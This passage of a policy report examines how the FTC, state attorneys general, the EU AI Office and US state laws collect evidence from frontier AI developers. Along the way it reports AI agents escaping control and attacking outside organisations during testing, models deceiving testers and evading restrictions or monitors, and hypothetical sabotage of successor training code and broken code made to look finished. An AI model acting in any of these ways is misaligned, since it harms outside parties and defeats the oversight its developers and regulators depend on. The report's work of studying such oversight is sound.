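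The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations, possibly including the evaluator METR. Constantin cites a CBS News report that the FTC intended to request information from METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, describe the investigation itself as covering a prominent safety watchdog. It isn't clear whether the FTC suspects METR of wrongdoing or only wants information from it.

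An evaluator's records would be valuable evidence. The FTC could compare METR's notes on a test with the developer's own account and look for findings missing from the published version. But developers give METR access voluntarily, and they may share less if they expect METR's files to reach an enforcement agency.

The FTC hasn't published the October demands, so outsiders can't assess individual questions. The reported subjects fit a deception case well because the FTC could compare what a company promised in its marketing with what happened according to its incident records. The demands could also produce some of the best federal evidence on alignment-relevant risk, since the incidents include models acting against their developers' instructions. Whether the public sees that evidence will depend largely on whether the FTC sues or settles.

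### The states' subpoenas

State attorneys general can investigate under their own consumer-protection laws. In June 2026 a coalition of them requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the states' concerns included sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Sycophancy can be a small alignment failure, because a developer may train a model to please people and end up with one that misleads them. Consumer law can easily cover sycophancy because it affects customers.

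After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall subpoenaed OpenAI for all potentially relevant documents, data and information to find out whether the company's alleged lack of safeguards had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena defines OpenAI to include its foundation, parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. By contrast, in its chatbot order, the FTC told companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, though they had to supply any they already held. The broader definition matters for a company with several legal entities because the one that receives a subpoena may not hold the records.

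### California's dispute with OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says the company sent him little beyond public information, blog posts that he calls self-serving, and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders. He says these communications described only selected incidents, and only in general terms.

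OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment.

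This reply is more about OpenAI's general openness than the specific allegation. The statements that Boone and Smalley quote don't explain what the company withheld from Bonta or why it redacted the communications. OpenAI could have had legitimate reasons, such as legal privilege, other companies' secrets or details that would help an attacker. Bonta's description also comes from a lawyer trying to win a case. The subpoenas, OpenAI's replies and any log of withheld documents would do more to settle the matter than either side's public statements.

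Bonta's investigation produced at least one important fact, if the complaint is accurate. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count is useful, but a regulator would also need to know when each incident happened, which model was involved, what caused it and how it was discovered. Without these details, Bonta can't tell whether OpenAI's monitoring caught most incidents quickly or outsiders had to report them.

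The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the details. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can rule on whether a redaction is justified. Bonta is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. The case may take years, and a settlement could end it before much evidence becomes public.

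A subpoena is most useful when the agency already knows which records to ask for. A company can dispute what counts as relevant if the agency requests "all relevant documents", but it has less room to substitute published material, such as a blog post, if the agency requests the incident log for a particular month and the names of the staff who maintain it. Regulators can learn which records exist from earlier filings, former employees or a first round of questions.

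### The lapsed reporting rule

The federal government briefly had a reporting requirement written for frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. For models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests.

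The executive order dealt with alignment-relevant risk more directly than the FTC's chatbot questions did. Its definition of a covered model mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception, and developers had to report any test results on self-replication. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the regulation.

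Quarterly reports would have reached officials much sooner than a 6(b) study. They would have been easier to check than ordinary corporate statements, because the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises. But companies could have asked for confidential treatment, so the public might have learned little. Critics also doubted that a law for mobilising industry let the president require regular reports from software developers in peacetime.

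### What consumer-protection law can reach

The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. Deception covers misleading claims that matter to consumers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Ferguson told MLex that he would apply these established standards to chatbots rather than try to create new legal doctrines for AI.

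The FTC polices deception, so it has a strong reason to ask about alignment when a company has made a specific promise. If a developer says it monitors all its internal agents around the clock, FTC lawyers can ask for records of monitoring coverage, alerts and downtime to check whether the claim was true. California's complaint takes a similar approach under state law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies.

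The same approach gives companies an incentive to promise less. A developer that publishes nothing about its internal monitoring gives the FTC less to call deceptive, even if its monitoring is worse than a competitor's. Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks weaken this incentive, because developers can no longer avoid the subject completely.

An unfairness case is harder when a model misbehaves inside the company and harms nobody. If a model inserts a flaw into the training code for its successor and staff find it the next day, the FTC would have to connect the episode to a likely injury to consumers. It might argue that the next model would have reached millions of people. Bonta has also sued under California's public nuisance law, which doesn't require the victims to be OpenAI's customers, but no court has decided yet whether that law covers testing AI models.

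The FTC can require answers about conduct that it has no power to punish. Section 6(b) covers a company's business, conduct, practices and management, so the agency could study how frontier developers use models internally without first identifying a deceived customer. It could probably include all the leading US developers with orders to fewer than ten companies. The best questions in the chatbot order would need only modest changes. The FTC could replace questions about harm to users with questions about every occasion on which a model evaded a restriction or interfered with monitoring, the safeguards the company rejected, and the concerns of the staff who run the monitors.

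A single study would still go out of date quickly. Section 6(b) allows the FTC to demand annual reports as well as special ones, so it could ask the same short set of questions every year and see how the answers changed. Even annual reports would be too slow for a model that begins dangerous work inside a company next week. To learn about that in time, a regulator would need companies to have a duty to report before internal use begins or soon after something goes wrong.

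## What do the EU's documentation duties tell the AI Office?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep documentation on every model and give it to the authorities on request, whereas an FTC study begins only when the commissioners choose a subject. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later, but by early December the Commission had published no findings from the answers.

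The Act calls the companies "providers" and gives them a basic set of duties for every general-purpose model. They have extra duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable ones. In its 2024 form, the Act presumed that a model belonged to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's lapsed executive order.

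### What every provider has to document

The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires a provider to produce a technical file for the authorities, a guide for companies that build products on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. The provider must keep the technical file up to date, but only has to hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the file or the guide unless the model has systemic risk.

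The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical file. The table's last column is a judgement of how much each item could help a reader assess alignment-relevant risk.

| Required item | Models | Bearing on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, distribution and licence | All | Little |
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | All | Little |
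| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for building the model into other systems | All | Little |
| Training methods, main design choices with reasons, and what the model is designed to optimise for | All | Some |
| Training and testing data, including where it came from and how the provider filtered it | All | Some |
| Computing power and training time | All | Little |
| Energy consumption | All | None |
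| Evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results | Systemic risk only | High |
| Measures for adversarial testing, such as red-teaming | Systemic risk only | High |
| Changes to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning (further training to adjust its behaviour) | Systemic risk only | High |
| How the system's software components fit together | Systemic risk only | Some |

Most of the basic list would suit an engineer building a product on the model. The item closest to alignment is what the model is designed to optimise for. A provider might answer that it rewarded the model for finishing coding tasks and pleasing human reviewers. That answer describes what the developer wanted the model to learn, but the model might instead have learned to make broken code look finished. The answer could help the AI Office decide where to look for such a mismatch, but it would probably be much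 the same whether or not the model had gone badly wrong.

Article 53 requires the file for any general-purpose model to include the results of its evaluation, but Annex XI lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. The annex also lets providers adjust the basic contents to the model's size and risk, so a provider of a smaller model could argue that a thin account of its tests is enough. The Commission could fix the mismatch or add new items, because it can amend the annex as technology develops without asking legislators to reopen the Act.

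### The extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 sets additional duties for models with systemic risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack. These risks include loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

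The second part of Annex XI sets out the matching documentation duties, but its wording leaves gaps. For evaluations, a provider has to describe its strategy and give the results, along with the criteria, the metrics and its method for identifying limitations. For adversarial testing, it has to describe in detail the measures it put in place to carry out the tests. A provider could describe the size of its red team, the schedule and the tools without reporting what the red team found. The findings might count as evaluation results, but the annex doesn't specify that they do.

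The same problem affects the item on alignment and fine-tuning. Suppose two developers both trained their models on examples of honest behaviour. One then measured how often its model still deceived testers, which was in one session out of fifty. The other never measured this. Both could truthfully write the same paragraph about their training methods, and the AI Office would learn of the difference only if the first developer included that test in its evaluation results.

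The annex doesn't mention near misses, monitoring of internal use, or the rejected safeguards and staff concerns that the FTC asked chatbot companies about. The AI Office can still ask about these in a separate request, but providers don't have to prepare answers in advance.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework for the company and send the AI Office a model report for each model. They have to address risks including loss of control and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

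Annex XI mostly requires descriptions, whereas a model report must give reasons. The developer has to connect the test results to a conclusion, much as in a safety case, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. The AI Office gets the full model report, while the public may see only a shorter version, such as a system card.

A framework must also specify who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the Code and offers a checklist. A provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

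Almost any company can draw up a chart of responsibilities. The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case had clear roles, including an independent adviser, but the adviser signed off work it hadn't read. The requirement about resources is more useful to a regulator because it can lead to questions whose answers may reflect badly on the company. The AI Office could ask how much computing power assurance staff requested last quarter and how much they got, or whether they have ever delayed a release.

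*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta was the most prominent non-signatory as of May. A company that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more information requests and should provide more detail.

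That gives companies a reason to sign. But it could also lead the AI Office to decide how closely to question a company by its attitude to the Code, when the risk its models pose would be a better guide. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Article 53 grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard, but says only that providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

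### How an Article 91 request works

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

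Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. The FTC can use section 6(b) to study a company's conduct in general, while the Commission can request only information that helps it decide whether the provider is complying with the Act. Article 91 also doesn't provide for a public report.

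Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. Wilson Sonsini warns that providers can be fined for failing to answer a request, or for answering it inaccurately, even without any other breach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not responding.

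Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released in the EU before August 2025 comply with the rules. This grace period probably matters little for the most capable models, because frontier developers replace them so often.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks made it sound less significant than it was. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

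The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv, but may not have asked most of them about safety. It sent the security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, declined to name them and said the Commission hadn't asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

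Under security, the AI Office asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they physically protect the infrastructure. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen later said the security topic included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

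The question about recommendations is a good one by the standards of the FTC's chatbot order. The AI Office could ask an evaluator such as METR what it had recommended and compare its answer with the developer's. A developer that had ignored the advice would have to admit it, give a reason or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The question about monitoring after release is less useful for the summer's incidents, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during testing.

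The subjects seem to have been chosen for different reasons. The security requests came a few weeks after the incidents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials had already said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were still mainly in cybersecurity, though she expected more serious ones later, such as help with biological weapons.

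On copyright, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Anyone can see that a public summary is missing, so the AI Office could choose these companies without inside knowledge. The answers may help authors and publishers, but the AI Office will learn almost nothing from them about whether a model deceives its overseers.

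### The follow-up questions

In follow-up questions, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions, which the news outlet Rapporteur reported.

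These questions address alignment much more directly than the August ones. The question about monitoring is especially useful because it concerns a weakness that several developers may share and have little reason to disclose. Many developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a new model writes out less of its reasoning, the same monitor could catch less misconduct, even though the company's description of the monitor stayed the same. A good answer would therefore compare how much misconduct the monitor caught with the old model and with the new one.

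The Scientific Panel has been looking at the same problem. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Most of its members work in universities, and some may be better able than a general regulator to spot an evasive answer on these subjects.

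The incident count will need more careful interpretation, because a company can lower it by defining "incident" more narrowly. The Commission has asked two companies the same question, so it can compare their definitions. If one company reports more incidents, that might mean worse containment, more testing or better detection.

So far the requests have produced no public result. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

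### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The two cases may depend on whether the EU AI Act applies to testing at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, notes that providers come under the Act only if they place a model on the EU market. Constantin reports that lawyers who spoke about the cases in October said the research exemption put the tests outside the Act's scope.

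But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The companies could reply that a model still in development isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act's definition, and that Article 55 therefore doesn't apply to it.

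As a middle position, the AI Office could require a provider that has released a model to account for dangerous behaviour it saw during testing, because that behaviour is evidence about the product it now sells. This would give the AI Office much of the information it wants about released models, but only after the danger in testing had passed. It wouldn't help with a model that a company uses only for its own research.

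Providers do have one earlier duty, which is to report a model still in development once they know it will be among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. From that report, the AI Office learns that a model exists, and perhaps when to start asking questions. But if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers say, a provider could also argue that detailed questions about testing aren't needed to assess its compliance. The Commission may have to defend its answer to that argument in court.

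### Five items against the three tests

The table applies the tests from the earlier discussion of box-ticking to five things that a provider of a model with systemic risk might give the AI Office.

| Item | Would a developer with inadequate safeguards answer differently? | Can someone else check it? | Can the AI Office act on it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Largely, from computing records | Yes, to decide which duties apply |
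| Description of the testing strategy | Only if it names the scores that count as failure | Partly, from dated test plans | Yes, if it arrives before the tests |
| Evaluation results | Often, if the tests are hard to pass | Yes, by repeating tests on the model | Only if they arrive before release |
| Description of alignment training | Probably not | Partly, from training records | Rarely, because the training is over |
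| Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Often, in the assumptions | Partly, by testing the assumptions | Only if someone reads it before release |

Training compute is precise and fairly easy to check. It helps the AI Office identify the most capable models, and a large jump from one model to the next suggests that old test results may no longer apply. But it doesn't show how careful a developer is. Article 53 lets the Commission set standard methods for measuring compute and energy use, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Common methods for measuring how often models deceive testers would be harder to write, but the AI Office would learn far more about alignment from the results.

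A description of the testing strategy is little more than a formality unless it names the tests and the failing scores in advance, as a clinical trial registration does. If it does, the AI Office can compare the strategy with the results and ask about any test whose results are missing.

The argument about remaining risk varies the most in quality. Suppose a provider says the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable because the model works in a sealed environment, a monitor checks every action, and staff can shut it down within five minutes. The AI Office can ask when someone last tried to break out of the environment, how many planted attacks the monitor missed, and how long the latest shutdown drill took. A weak provider may be unable to answer at least one of these questions.

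Another provider might write that its robust safeguards keep the risk low. The AI Office couldn't test that claim. Its vagueness is some evidence of a problem, since a developer with good test results has a reason to cite them, but the evidence is weak because lawyers at careful companies also prefer vague sentences. The AI Office would do better to send the report back with questions than to guess why it is vague.

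### Who reads the answers?

All of this depends on people with the time and knowledge to read the documents. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer outside experts can evaluate frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

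The comparison between 40 and 160 is rough because the two figures may not cover the same jobs. But the AI Office's small team has to follow several companies that release new models every few months, and each model report may rest on hundreds of tests. If the staff can't read a report closely before the model comes out, the careful argument the Code requires will have little effect on the release.

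In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups say that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. More staff to read the reports would help with vague or inconsistent ones, but they couldn't detect a false test result from the text alone. The Commission's power to evaluate models directly is meant to help with that.

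The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, gave providers of general-purpose models no extra time and left the AI Office's new powers over those models in place. They postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for specified sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The AI Office also has to enforce the rules on transparency and prohibited practices for some AI systems, including those made by the same company as the underlying model.

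The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice, and doesn't expect to supervise mainly through formal requests. The AI Office held these meetings for a year before it could issue fines, and used them to assess compliance, clarify questions and improve how providers handle systemic risk. It said it would continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and use its formal powers when dialogue wasn't enough.

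This is a sensible way to use a small staff. An official who doesn't understand a test result can ask about it the same day, and a provider may share a half-finished analysis that its lawyers would keep out of a formal reply. Mätzler, whose firm saw the approach from the providers' side, calls it very cooperative. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked or whether a company changed anything as a result.

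Voluntary cooperation also didn't give the AI Office enough information about the summer's incidents, the two cases where it most needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of a Euronews report. The companies may have left things out for innocent reasons, such as unfinished internal investigations. By December, the Commission was still working through the formal replies to questions about events in July.

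## What do the reports required by US state laws reveal?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on public documents than the EU's rules, under which model reports go mainly to the AI Office, and New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. A watchdog has already used the public documents to find an apparent gap between what OpenAI promised and what it published. Readers have learned much less from them about whether any company's models could escape its control.

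### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's full text.

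Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

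The law also requires a "transparency report", its name for a model report, by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains almost nothing about safety. It gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card.

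The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore leave out a model's habit of deceiving testers if it judged the habit unlikely to lead to harm on that scale.

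SB 53 also ties the transparency report to release, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI had never released. SB 53 therefore didn't require a transparency report on that model. California learns about such models mainly through the confidential summaries on internal use.

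Even for released models, a company has some freedom to decide when an update is large enough to need a new report. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case in which users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days, while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model.

### Rules that each company writes for itself

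SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten topics, but sets no standard for how well it must handle them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that deceives testers in more than 1% of sessions, and another promises to consider deception as part of a holistic review. Both have complied with the law by describing their approach. If each then releases a model that deceives testers in 5% of sessions, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

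SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's framework binding. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

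A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, well below the 3% that the EU can impose, and it is a far smaller share for the largest developers. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might still damage its reputation with customers, investors or other regulators.

Earlier, stronger versions of California's bill included independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. According to the committee, legislators dropped or weakened these provisions to address opponents' concerns. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures.

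Critics and supporters disagree about whether SB 53 is too weak. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* considers the law's lack of rigid technical requirements a strength because it leaves room for experimentation.

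There is a fairly strong case for letting developers experiment with different tests for loss of control, because it has no agreed measure. But a state could still require them to name each test and its failing score in advance, as in a clinical trial registration.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up with.

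California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require much the same content. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act requires frameworks and transparency reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and it closely mirrors both earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

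The California and New York laws differ more in who reads the confidential material. In California, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main job is to prepare for and respond to disasters. New York is setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office's staff may have more experience reading confidential filings from companies reluctant to disclose their weaknesses, but it will still need people who understand AI.

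Illinois's main addition is outside audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. In California, a developer only has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so it could comply by reporting that none did. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors, who would verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to accounting firms.

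The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public and others to judge the models. An accountant, however, checks a company's books against common accounting standards. If each AI developer writes the rules that its auditor checks, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

### What two frameworks promise about loss of control

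The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in both California and the EU, sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A Tier 2 model can do the work of a human expert on long tasks and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". At Tier 3, people monitoring the model and its written reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading their control.

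These descriptions cover the right things. If OpenAI placed a model in Tier 2, readers would learn that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might miss misconduct. But OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. It mentions preset performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but doesn't publish them. The framework also doesn't specify which safeguards each loss-of-control tier requires.

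xAI's framework of August 2025 was much more precise. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as the truth. A week later, Model Republic reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

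| Developer | Promise | Could an outsider show that the company broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Yes, if the company or someone else publishes the score |
| OpenAI | Not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Hardly, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| OpenAI | To decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report | No, because the decision is internal |
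| OpenAI | To publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Yes, by comparing dated versions |

xAI's 50% limit on lying is a low standard that an untrustworthy model could meet. But it allowed an outsider to notice the conflict within days, and xAI then had to give a reason that others could criticise. OpenAI's easiest promise to check concerns paperwork, while its central promise about dangerous models depends on the company's own judgement.

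SB 53 wasn't yet in force when xAI released the coding model. Today, a large developer that did the same could face a penalty, but one that had promised only a holistic review probably wouldn't. A lawyer at either company would therefore have good reason to advise against publishing a number.

Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, covers sabotage by AI as well as loss of control. In its separate, voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises regular risk reports and sets out a process for external review. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy wouldn't violate the SB 53 rule that companies must follow their published framework, but Anthropic could still be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

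### Changes that companies don't point out

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would have learned about the change.

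For 64% of the material changes, the company didn't say in its account what had changed or in which direction. It mentioned the general subject of about half of these changes, but not of the rest, which made up 30% of all material changes. Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened commitments than those that strengthened them.

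For example, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for when a model speeds up AI research enough to be dangerous. The old threshold was a substantial acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, such as a doubling. The new version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no figure. In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu's percentages depend on judgements about what counts as a material change and what counts as disclosing it. Claude models did much of the coding, including the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, the share of undisclosed changes differed by only a few percentage points. That suggests the result doesn't depend on one model, but different models from the same company could make the same mistakes.

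SB 53's duty to justify changes hasn't obviously helped. The rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five they completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. It's unclear whether xAI owed California a justification, partly because the law doesn't define what counts as a material modification of the whole framework.

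Zhu proposes that companies be required either to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, or to publish a marked-up copy showing all the edits. This would take little effort. When Anthropic published a marked-up copy for a small revision, it showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries omitted two.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that openness was already declining. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition came out shortly before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline for judging the law. A high score doesn't mean a company's models are safe, since companies also earn points for openness about subjects, such as training data, that have little to do with loss of control.

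### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

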